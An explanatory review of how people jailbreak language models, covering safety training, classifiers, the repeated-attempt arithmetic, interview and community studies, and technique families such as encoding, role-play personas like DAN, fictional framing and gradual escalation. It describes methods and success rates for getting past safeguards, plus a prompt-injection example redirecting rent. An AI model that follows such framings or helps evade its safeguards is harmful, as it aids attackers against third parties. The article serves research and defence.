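# How people jailbreak deployed language models by trial and error, and how the practice is studied

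## What jailbreaking is and how the search works

Jailbreaking a large language model means getting it to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A user who asks one for malicious software or for help with a chemical weapon should get a refusal, a reply in which the model declines all or part of the request. Some users then reword the request, read the reply and reword it again, sometimes for hours. An input or series of inputs that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak.

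People jailbreak models out of curiosity, for pay, or to commit crimes. Developers also hire people to do it as part of red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. The harm from either kind can be trivial or serious.

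### The safeguards

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then train it on a much smaller set of examples and ratings, partly so that it follows instructions and partly so that it declines harmful ones. Training it to decline harmful instructions is called safety training. This gives the model a learned tendency rather than a list of banned topics to check requests against, and the tendency holds for most inputs but fails for some.

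Many developers add safety classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor a conversation and block harmful requests or answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes such a system for Claude, the company's assistant. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what to allow (college chemistry homework, for instance) and what to block, generates artificial examples from the rules and trains the classifiers on those examples. A detector that needs very little compute screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing a reply. It sends anything suspicious to a stronger classifier that uses more compute and checks the question and answer together. An answer about "food flavourings", for example, can seem harmless when read without the question that used the phrase as code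 for something else. Because the first detector's alarms only trigger this second check, it can be oversensitive without necessarily causing false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

Account monitoring works more slowly. The taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from NIST, the US standards institute (2025), lists the usual measures: logging what users do, banning those whose intentions appear malicious, checking identities and capping the number of queries. One refused request is weak evidence of bad intent, but two hundred refused versions of the same request from one account are hard to explain innocently. A ban then interrupts the search, even if the user could eventually have overcome every refusal.

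None of these layers stops every attack. NIST warns that attackers can also fool the detection systems, and that these systems may fail on the same inputs as the models they guard. Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Jailbreaking is easy to confuse with prompt injection, but in a jailbreak the user writes the hostile text. In a prompt injection, according to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a third party slips instructions into the conversation, typically by hiding them in a web page, email or file that the model will process. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tenant who asks an AI agent to read the landlord's notices and adjust the monthly rent payment. One notice contains a planted line that redirects the rent to a different bank account, making the tenant the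 victim. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and any victim is usually someone outside the conversation.

The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and the vocabulary still overlaps. NIST uses "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user's own instructions compete with higher-trust instructions from the application's designer, which fits many jailbreaks. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, which helps much more when the hostile text arrives in a stranger's email than when it comes from the user.

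### The search loop

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early formal definition of jailbreaking. An attacker takes a prompt P that a model has learned to refuse, submits a modified prompt P′, and succeeds if the reply is an on-topic answer to P. The attacker sees only the chat window, not the model's weights or training data, but can choose each new P′ based on the replies to earlier ones.

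That last freedom turns a series of tries into a search. Wei and colleagues used a mild example, a question about which tools would cut down a stop sign. Someone asking this sends a first attempt and reads the reply, which may be a flat refusal, a full answer or something in between, such as general remarks about road signs without the useful part. The person then guesses what triggered the refusal, which could be a particular word, the apparent purpose, the form of the request or something said earlier in the conversation. The refusal may also have come from a classifier rather than the model. The person changes the suspected trigger in the next attempt, reads the new reply and either tries again or stops. Each attempt may start in a fresh chat, or the attempts may form a multi-turn conversation, in which later inputs build on earlier replies.

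It is hard to tell when a jailbreak has worked and the search can stop, because a model can reply without either refusing or answering the question. Wei and colleagues therefore sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, such as a reply about bath bombs to a question about bombs. They did not score the answers for accuracy or quality, because they were interested in getting past the refusal. Someone who wants to use the answer needs it to be accurate, but often cannot check whether it is.

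### What a refusal gives away

An attacker learns from any refusal that the input failed, and learns more if the refusal explains why. In the rent example, suppose a safeguard blocks the redirected payment. If it returns only a fixed message, the attacker learns only that the payment was blocked, but the agent also abandons the tenant's legitimate rent change. If it explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the agent looks for a second record and the attacker forges one. Man and colleagues looked for messages that help the honest user without stating a condition that an attacker could fake.

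They also measured how much a safeguard's explanations help an attacker. With a silent safeguard, 30.3% of the attacker's harmful goals took effect. With explanations written according to hand-made rules, 39.3% did. With messages that their system had learned by playing against an attacker, the figure was 31.1%, and 9.8 percentage points more of the legitimate tasks finished. The attacker in these tests was an AI model and the targets were agents handling tools such as bank transfers, so the percentages do not carry over to a person arguing with a chatbot. The same dilemma still applies there, because an assistant that explains which part of a request it objects to is more useful to a nurse or novelist who asked in good faith, but also helps everybody else narrow down their guesses.

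*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that gives attackers false feedback. It replaces refusals with harmless text that looks like a successful jailbreak, so that an automated attack (a program or AI model that searches for jailbreaks without a person writing each prompt) counts this text as a success and stops. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, one multi-turn automated attack achieved 77% of a set of harmful goals without this defence and 13% with it. A search evidently depends on a reliable signal of success as much as on clues from failure. It is doubtful that the defence would work against people, because the decoys include strings of symbols that supposedly encode instructions, and anyone who tried to decode them would soon find that they encode nothing.

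### Why safety training can fail

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why rewording works. They wrote about GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, models from spring 2023 that are long out of date, but their terms are still in use.

They called one explanation competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a request in which refusing would mean breaking an innocent-looking instruction or producing a very improbable piece of text. One kind of attack tells the model how to begin its reply. The model has learned to follow harmless instructions about an opening line, and once a reply has begun in an agreeable tone, a sudden refusal is unlike almost anything in the pretraining text. The wording of the opening mattered. On GPT-4, an attack of this kind worked on 22% of the test requests,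 while a version that opened with a neutral greeting worked on 6%.

The other explanation, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers a far wider range of languages, formats and codes than safety training does. The model can therefore understand some requests without having learned to refuse anything that looks like them. Requests in an unusual encoding were the clearest case. GPT-4 could read them, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not, so the added ability had created a new vulnerability.

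To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues ran 30 techniques against 32 harmful requests taken from the developers' own red teaming. The best single technique worked on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude v1.3. For each model, every request succeeded with at least one of 28 techniques. The role-play jailbreak that did best on GPT-4 worked on 75% of requests there but never worked on Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role-play. Other techniques still worked on Claude, so an attacker who can try several needs only one that the safety training didn't cover.

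"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem, and that safeguards would have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter cannot block a message in a code it is unable to decode. Anthropic's detector is one way to meet this requirement, because it uses the activations of the same model that has to process the request.

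Later researchers have kept the two categories. NIST uses them to organise its list of manual jailbreaking methods. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalization: techniques that a model resists individually can succeed in combination, because the combination is less like anything in the safety training.

The account of what happens inside the model has changed. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mostly alters the first few tokens of a reply, which they called shallow safety alignment. A model that starts with a refusal continues refusing, but if something pushes it past that opening, little of the safety training is left to stop it. This would explain why attacks that target the opening line worked so well. They also found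 that training which reaches further into the reply makes some common attacks less effective. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow in this sense. It reports a training method in which the model assesses the request before committing to a decision, and the effect of the training spreads over the whole assessment.

Researchers also study how models recognise harm separately from how they refuse. They can find one direction in a model's activations that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model is about to refuse. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites evidence that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal without reversing the judgment of harm. *HARC* (2026) compared three attacks and found a different pattern in each. A well-known role-play jailbreak suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. An automated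 rewriting attack made the request register as harmless, although the refusal signal was active. An attack that hides the request in computer code suppressed both signals. The role-play pattern looks like competing objectives and the code pattern like mismatched generalization, but the match is loose, and the rewriting attack fits neither very well.

*HARC* also found that after the role-play and rewriting attacks, both signals came back strongly while the model was writing its answer, too late for it to change course. This is a good argument for classifiers that keep running during the reply, because a separate system can still read the harm signal and cut the answer off even if the model fails to act on it.

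### What repetition adds

All of this concerns why a given attempt might work. A patient attacker also benefits from plain arithmetic. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same request can meet a refusal nine times and an answer the tenth. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

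1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1%, that comes to 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The odds pass one half at the 69th attempt.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A safeguard that stops 99 attempts in 100 is strong against somebody who asks only once. The table also shows why any attack success rate needs a definition. It can mean the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of harmful goals on which at least one attempt succeeded, and the same results can give 1% by the first measure and 95% by the second.

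Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested the simplest form of the search, which is to repeat a request unchanged. They gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, older model from Meta, without any jailbreak technique. No request succeeded when the model answered each one once. They then sent each request 100 times, selected one of the 100 answers, and counted the request as a success if that answer passed. All 50 requests succeeded under a crude check that only looks for the absence of stock refusal phrases, and 25 succeeded under a stricter check in which another AI model scored how specific and convincing the answer was.

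Those two results differ because repeated sampling creates more chances for the judge to make a mistake, as well as the model. By the same formula, a judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as jailbreaks has a 63% chance of reporting at least one in 100 harmless replies. Some of the replies Nguyen and colleagues collected were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Even the stricter figure relies on an AI judge, but a rise from none to half is too large to dismiss. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) also found that measured success rises with the number of replies, and that much of the gain comes early.

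The flattening suggests the formula's first error, which is to treat all goals as equally hard. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success for half of the goals and no chance for the other half. The average chance is 1%, so the formula predicts a 95% success rate after 300 attempts. The true rate is about 50%, and more attempts cannot raise it above that.

Real data look like a smoother version of this. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which a program sent many randomly altered versions of 159 harmful requests to models from 2024. The formula held for each individual request. The average success rate across all requests rose far more slowly, following a power law, because a minority of requests had such a small chance of success on each attempt that they took very many attempts to succeed. The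 exception was Llama 3 8B, another small Meta model, on which every request succeeded within the budget, so there was no such minority to slow the average.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law and proposes a different formula for the requests that resist many attempts. It gives the chance that one reply to one wording is a successful jailbreak as exp(−α − η/T), where α is a barrier specific to the request, η is a further barrier that varies with the wording, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Repeating a wording gives another try against the same two barriers, while rewording the request draws a new η and keeps α the same. When fitted to at most 100 rewordings per request, the formula predicted success rates at 10,000 rewordings on small open models. It implies that fewer requests resist long attacks than a power law would suggest,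 so a defender who extrapolates a power law from a short test may underestimate how often a long attack succeeds. Biroli states that the framework does not cover attacks that revise each prompt in response to the last reply.

Those are exactly the attacks that people make. For a human searcher the formula needs a different chance at each step. Write h₁ for the chance that the first attempt succeeds, h₂ for the chance that the second does given that the first failed, and so on. The probability of success within k attempts is then

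1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₖ),

which is always true and, unfortunately, predicts nothing until somebody measures the h's. Learning from replies should make them rise. Zhao and colleagues give some evidence of that for an automated attacker that revised its prompts against an input filter. Counting only attacks that eventually succeeded, 12% had done so by the first step, 26% by the second, 36% by the third, 80% by the fourth and all of them by the fifth. The final 100% is true by construction and means nothing. The timing does mean something. If the chance per step had been constant, whatever its size, at least 60% of the successes would have come in the first three steps, and mixing easy goals with hard ones would not lower that figure. Only 36% did. Later attempts really were better than early ones, although without a comparison run in which the attacker got no feedback, nobody can tell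 how much of the improvement came from reading the refusals.

Other things lower the chance of success. People get attached to a wrong guess and keep sending variations of it. In a multi-turn conversation, earlier refusals remain in the text the model uses to produce its next reply. An account ban reduces the chance to zero, at least temporarily. Each failure also makes it more likely that the goal can never be achieved. In the example where this is true of half of all goals, 100 failures raise the probability from 50% to 88%.

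A person searching for a jailbreak rarely knows whether more attempts would eventually succeed. Forty refusals in a row have a 67% chance of occurring if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and are certain if no attempt can succeed. If the person gives up at that point, the record doesn't show whether the safeguard would have failed with more attempts.

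## Interviews with people who jailbreak for curiosity and for work

Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, people were posting screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. They had no agreed name for the activity, and researchers knew little about how they did it. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models that winter. PLOS ONE published the study in January 2025, and researchers still cite it. *What Victims Take Away* (2026), for example, relies on it for the view that attacking models is a craft people learn by practising and sharing results.

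### How the interviews worked

Inie and colleagues first approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The 28 interviewees included researchers and engineers, a penetration tester, a game designer, an artist and somebody who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The video interviews totaled 1,603 minutes, or about 57 minutes each. After the first interview, the interviewers asked people to share their screen and attack a model live, because concrete examples made the conversation much more productive.

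Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method from sociology. With this method, researchers start without a hypothesis, build their categories from what people tell them, and let early interviews shape later ones. They stop recruiting when new interviews no longer add to the categories, which Inie and colleagues judged had happened after 28 interviews.

The authors analysed the transcripts mainly by coding them, which means attaching short labels to passages. They attached 265 different labels to more than 2,000 passages, grouped the labels into 16 categories and arranged the most important categories around a central activity. Two authors coded three interviews together and then invited one of the interviewees to join them as an analyst. This was apparently Stray, whom the acknowledgements list among the participants. The three of them divided up ten more interviews and coded two jointly,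 and Inie coded the last 13 alone. The coding of nearly half the interviews therefore depended on one person's judgement, and another analyst was also an interviewee. This is less of a problem for a study that describes the range of what people do than for one that counts how many people do each thing, and the authors mostly avoided counting. When they write "many", they mean 7 to 13 people.

Inie and colleagues counted what their interviewees called the activity. Six said prompt engineering, four said red teaming and only two said jailbreaking. At least 18 other terms came up once each, including scrying, alchemy and spellcasting. The researchers chose "red teaming" but used it to cover more than attacks made with the owner's permission, because most interviewees did the activity in their own time.

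### Why they do it

Most interviewees attacked models because they enjoyed it or found it interesting. One interviewee would start by idly wondering whether a model would do something, enter "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" and lose an hour or two. Some made a game of reaching a fixed goal, such as extracting a drug recipe or advice on raising the dead, and one set these goals as challenges for friends and family. Failed attempts could also be fun. One person wanted a fight between two fictional characters, got a scene in which the characters discussed their feelings and hugged, and preferred it.

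Many were also worried about harm. One wanted the public to see that a clever opponent could defeat the safeguards, so that people would not trust developers who claimed to have their models under control. Offensive text got most of the press coverage, but most interviewees cared more about misinformation, automated hacking and applications that obey hostile instructions. Some had professional reasons, because they already worked on a red team or hoped to be hired for that work. Others liked the attention a good jailbreak brought on social media.

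A later survey found one motive missing from this list. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, questioned 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. About a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give. More than half of those who answered had never met a refusal, and among the 338 who had, 231 (68%) had tried to get around it. Entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting a particular piece of information were about equally common reasons. One respondent said the chatbot had misread an innocent request, in which case the jailbreak was a way around a mistaken refusal. Grosse and Ebert counted any attempt to overturn a refusal, however mild the request, so their figures do not show how many people wanted something dangerous.

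Inie and colleagues define the activity as non-malicious, manual and a team effort. None of their interviewees expressed any wish to do harm, but the researchers concede that people would be unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview. They had also chosen to interview people who write prompts by hand and share their jailbreaks openly, so the three features describe the sample well but are not evidence about everyone who jailbreaks models.

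### How they describe trial and error

Most of the non-professional interviewees estimated spending 15 minutes to an afternoon on each attack, or up to a day if they planned to write about it. These estimates come from memory and do not separate successes from failures, so they cannot be used to measure how long a first success takes.

The interviewees rarely planned an attack in detail and instead used each reply to decide on the next move. *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, an article about the study from NVIDIA, where Derczynski works, describes how an experienced person judges from the replies how close an attack is to working. If the model seems about to refuse, the person backs off or opens a new chat with a slightly different approach. If it seems close to complying, the person keeps trying small variations.

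One interviewee looked for each fault in a reply and rewrote the prompt to fix it. Another complained that an unwanted element in a long conversation, such as werewolves in a story, could be removed only by going back to before it appeared. A third drew up a grid, with kinds of attack along one side and attributes such as race, gender and age along the other, to see where a model was most likely to produce biased text. Most interviewees kept no systematic record of their prompts or the replies, although many said they ought to. As a result, nobody can reconstruct how many attempts their successes took.

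The interviewees learned a great deal from each other. One estimated that the active core on Twitter was at most a dozen people, who passed ideas back and forth like improvising actors. A professional red team that had begun with an academic framework started over and developed its techniques the way Twitter users did.

Several interviewees credited their results to intuition. One rejected the word "toolbox" because people usually know what a tool does, and preferred to talk of powders and potions with unknown contents. A recent experiment suggests that such intuition helps, which interviews alone cannot establish. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 components of known jailbreaks and combined them into 1,500 complete jailbreaks. They assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red teamer assembled the other 500 based on what tends to work in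 practice. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful goals in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks. Against Grok 4.5, a model from SpaceXAI, 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert's were universal. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%.

The expert combinations came from only one person, who had not tailored them to either model. The random and expert sets also did well and badly in the same places, so experience seems to have helped more with exploiting known weaknesses than with finding new ones.

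Interviewees had no common standard for success. Professionals were looking for failures, while hobbyists often wanted the model to obey, and people ended an attack when the output was good enough for them. One interviewee used a stricter test, attacking a model whose hidden instructions they had written themselves, so they could tell whether it had revealed something it was supposed to withhold or had made something up. Another observed that some people regenerate a reply 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and call the model 12% toxic. That figure is the success rate per attempt for a single prompt, and it is weak evidence of how the model behaves in general.

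### The families of technique

Inie and colleagues catalogued 12 strategies under five headings: language, rhetoric, possible worlds, fictionalizing and stratagems. They divided the strategies into 35 techniques, but one appears under two strategies, so only 34 are distinct. The table regroups the strategies by what the attacker changes.

| What the attacker changes | Strategies in the study | Techniques | Likely weakness |
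|---|---|---|---|
| Language or format | Code and encoding, prompt injection, stylizing | 15 | Gaps in the coverage of safety training; no reliable boundary between the developer's text and the user's |
| Framing | Emulations, world building, switching genres, re-storying | 7 | The tendency to continue a text in keeping with its setting |
| Persona | Roleplaying | 3 | The conflict between playing a part and refusing |
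| Course of the conversation | Persuasion and manipulation, Socratic questioning, scattershot, meta-prompting | 10 | The influence of earlier turns; randomness in the replies |

Some strategies change the language or format of a request. Requests written in code or in an unusual encoding exploit mismatched generalization. Stylizing is subtler and includes changes in formality, politeness and choice of synonyms. One interviewee, who wrote to models like a professor setting an assignment, mentioned the theory that badly written questions on the internet tend to get bad answers and that models reproduce the pattern. If so, good writing would improve the answers whether or not the request was forbidden, and several of the 35 techniques are simply skills for writing good prompts. The strategy called prompt injection in the study imitates instructions from the developer. It can work because the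 developer's instructions and the user's message reach the model as one stream of text.

In framing, the attacker places the request in a setting where it seems acceptable, such as an imaginary world with different ethics, a simulated computer, an emergency or a poem. A model that has learned to continue text plausibly tends to stay within the setting. One interviewee recalled a safeguard written as a story in which a character vetted each request. An attacker got past it by continuing the story, because the model treated the security check as part of it.

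In a persona jailbreak, the user claims some authority or gives the model a character to play. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) that models associate certain roles, such as a criminal or an unfiltered AI, with unmoderated speech. Playing such a role well also means not refusing, so this is a case of competing objectives.

**Course of the conversation.** In escalation, the attacker starts with an innocuous request and asks for a little more at each turn, so a filter that checks messages one at a time may not find any that are clearly harmful. Other techniques distract the model with a second task or argue with it. Giarrusso and colleagues think that models can be persuaded because they have learned patterns of social influence from human dialogue. Socratic questioning uses neutral-sounding questions about groups of people to bring out biases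 from the training data. Scattershot techniques rely on randomness. The attacker regenerates the reply, raises the temperature, or starts a new chat, which also clears earlier refusals. In meta-prompting, the attacker asks the model itself for suggestions.

The interviews record what people did and why they thought it worked. These explanations are mostly conjecture, and a technique may work for some other reason.

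### How far the findings reach

People who jailbreak in private, or who tried a few times and gave up, were unlikely to be among the 28 interviewees. When Inie and colleagues stopped hearing anything new, they had learned that further interviews in the same circle would add little, but not what people outside it would say. They approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and only four agreed to take part. The gender imbalance among the interviewees probably also partly reflects who jailbreaks. In the UK survey, women made up 42% of the regular users but 26% of those who had tried to get around a refusal.

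*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a later study of a different group, draws on interviews with 22 AI practitioners who had worked on red teaming. The interviewers based their questions on participants' published papers and datasets so that people would be less likely to idealise their work. This is a useful check on memory, but it favours people with a public record even more than recruitment through Twitter did.

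The occupation has also changed since the winter of the interviews, when formal red teams for language models barely existed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the people Anthropic later invited to attack its safeguards included full-time bounty hunters.

The study's biggest gap is that it doesn't measure success. One interviewee struggled to think of a time when the attackers had failed, but people who keep no records may forget their failures. The taxonomy gives no success rates for its techniques. It shows that at least one person used each of them, at a time when models were much easier to jailbreak.

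### Which techniques have lasted

Many of the attacks that the interviewees demonstrated had stopped working on the most popular models by the time the study came out. Some interviewees had watched developers block attacks from one week to the next, partly because the people who found them published them so openly. Inie told Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, that the exact wording of an attack is unlikely to transfer between models, but the strategy behind it usually transfers much better. Timm and colleagues built their collection on the same assumption, taking ideas from papers, forums and chat servers but writing most of the prompts afresh because they expected developers to have patched the widely shared versions.

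All four families appear in that collection and in the challenge that Giarrusso and colleagues ran for 48 master's students in Rome. Each student had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. Of their 1,364 conversations, 185 (14%) succeeded. Most conversations combined several techniques, so the categories overlap. About half used role-play or a fictional or harmless-looking frame, and 15% of those succeeded. The success rate was slightly higher, at 17%, for conversations that escalated gradually or that planted false premises or bad examples. Encodings and other disguises had the lowest success rate of the named families, at 9%, and asking outright worked 6% of the time.

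Encoding probably came last because a model as weak as Minerva-7B often cannot read an encoded request. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on much stronger Claude models, and 19 of them used ciphers, although most of the 28 now almost never get past Anthropic's deployed classifier. Repetition among attackers may help classifiers, since *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that most attacks still depend on strategies devised by people and that their recycled patterns make them easier to detect.

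One interviewee had predicted that attacks based on real ambiguity about what is appropriate would keep working longer than blunt orders to disregard the rules. The Rome results give this some support, since the family of attacks that includes such orders succeeded 12% of the time, less often than fiction or escalation. But the difference is small and provides little evidence about stronger models.

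By July 2026, the success of a family of techniques depended heavily on which company had built the target model. None of the 1,500 combinations that Timm and colleagues tried was universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while hundreds were universal against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Success also depended on the subject of the request. The expert's set included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, which did no better than the older model in the other four areas. SpaceXAI seems to have strengthened its defences around biology without making the model more resistant to the techniques themselves.

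Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks. They left out methods that revise a prompt in response to the target's replies because these would have cost too much to run on this scale, but they note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Their results therefore do not show how well Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would have resisted a person who kept reading the replies and adjusting the prompt, as Inie's interviewees did.

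## Jailbreak prompts shared in online communities

Someone who wants a jailbreak can often copy a prompt that another person has already tested. Less than a month after ChatGPT's release, a Reddit user posted a long one written in ordinary English. It asked the model to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character exempt from the usual rules, according to Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots*. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked DAN and hundreds of other shared jailbreaks through the following year.

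### Where the prompts came from

"Do Anything Now" collected 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and classed 1,405 of them (9%) as jailbreaks. Three websites supplied 509 of the jailbreaks, six servers on the chat platform Discord supplied 469, three Reddit forums supplied 425, and two existing datasets supplied the other two. The largest single source was FlowGPT, a website where users publish and tag prompts of all kinds.

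The people who posted the prompts largely decided what counted as a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues looked for tags such as "jailbreak" and treated everything posted in communities devoted to the subject as a candidate. Three people independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks. They judged the prompts by their purpose, so the collection could include prompts that had never worked. The researchers found their Discord servers through a public directory, so the most private groups are missing.

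At least 803 accounts posted jailbreaks, and 632 of them did so only once. Shen and colleagues took this as a sign that most of the posters were amateurs, although a professional could also post only once. Another 28 accounts kept revising and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. These accounts were fewer than 4% of the total but produced nearly a fifth of the collection. The most prolific, on Discord, posted 36 prompts in 250 days, targeting GPT-3.5 first and then GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models appeared.

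### How the prompts spread

The study's often-cited 131 "jailbreak communities" are clusters of similar texts, not groups of people. Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreaks by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked prompts whose similarity was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 4,500 of the nearly one million pairs were linked. A standard algorithm then divided this network into clusters with many links inside them and few between them. Three other algorithms gave 127, 130 and 140 clusters, so the choice of algorithm made little difference. The 0.5 threshold could have mattered more. Because the method compares spelling, it separates prompts that express the same idea in different words.

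About nine in ten clusters were small and short-lived, averaging two accounts, two sources and 42 days between the first and last posting. The big clusters averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. The original DAN prompt and its close variants circulated from January 8 to October 11, 2023.

New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One cluster, which the researchers named "Anarchy", took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post it publicly because they expected that to lead to detection. From September 2023, the websites became the main outlet, with over 75% of new jailbreaks, and some users began to package a prompt and a model together as a ready-made service.

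### Whether they worked

To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues took 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted at the time and had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each. They chose five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters and asked every question five times with every prompt, producing 107,250 replies per model. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question rather than describing the subject in general terms. Another AI model judged the replies and agreed with human labels on about 90% of a sample of 400.

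The attack success rate here is the share of all replies judged successful. For GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, it averaged 69% with a shared jailbreak and 41% without one. The rate without a jailbreak was so high because the restricted subjects included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, and the model answered most questions on those anyway. A jailbreak could also cause a refusal, as when a sexual role-play prompt led the model to decline to write campaign emails because they were unrelated to the character's purpose.

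The effect of jailbreak prompts is easier to see on subjects that the model normally refused. For questions about illegal activity, the success rate rose from 5% without a jailbreak to 52% with the average shared prompt and 100% with the best one. For fraud, it rose from under 1% to 63% on average. Prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on models from other developers. Popularity was only a rough guide to how well a prompt worked. On GPT-3.5, 15 of the 55 prompts from the big clusters succeeded more than 95% of the time, as did 16 of 129 prompts that the researchers drew at random from the rest.

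These rates describe models from 2023. A repeat of the test on three successive versions of GPT-3.5 showed that most of the prompts stopped working within the year.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average shared prompt | Best shared prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. Prompts can stay online after they stop working, but the June figures suggest that a good prompt copied in March would probably still have worked in the summer.

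A cluster's disappearance also doesn't show when its prompts stopped working. Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's patches ended the spread of the DAN cluster. But people stopped posting its prompts almost four weeks before the November version that broke most of them, so they may already have moved to newer variants.

The November version refused the old prompts even when the attached question was what 1 + 1 makes. It had apparently learned to recognise the jailbreak itself, regardless of the question. This efficiently stops everyone who pastes in the same text, but it depends on the wording. When the researchers introduced random typing errors into 5% of the words, the average success rate rose from 10% back to 39%. Beating the patched rate took fewer than ten altered versions on average. That is a low bar when the rate is 10%, but it means one person willing to keep editing could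 get around a patch that had blocked thousands of copies.

### What a community changes about the search

The formula for repeated attempts explains part of a community's advantage. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and 200 people make five attempts each. Each person has about a 0.5% chance of finding a jailbreak, but the chance that at least one of them does is 63%, and that person can then share it with the rest. The actual gain from having more people is smaller, because people who copy each other's ideas tend to fail together. A community can also spread a long search across many accounts, so that no single account gets enough refusals to risk a ban.

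Once a prompt is public, newcomers can build on somebody else's trial and error. The comments also provide a crude form of testing. Shen and colleagues found that people commenting on a shared jailbreak often discussed whether it still worked, and JailbreakChat, a website that stopped updating in May 2023, let users vote on this. After a patch, most people could wait for one of the few dedicated accounts to post a revision instead of working out what had gone wrong.

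Copying also puts attackers at a disadvantage, because people who did not develop a prompt seldom know which parts of it matter. They therefore have little reason to remove anything, which may be why shared jailbreaks kept growing. These prompts averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts, and their length peaked in the months when OpenAI released new versions. Yet Shen and colleagues found no reliable link between a prompt's length and its success.

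*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared jailbreaks with ordinary chat across more than two million conversations, looking for signs of unusual skill in measures such as variety of vocabulary and how far a program could compress the text. The jailbreaks were no more complex, even those from communities devoted to jailbreaking. This reveals little about the effort behind them, since a simple prompt can be the last of 200 attempts. Forum data also omit that effort, because people post the version that worked and leave out the hours and failures before it.

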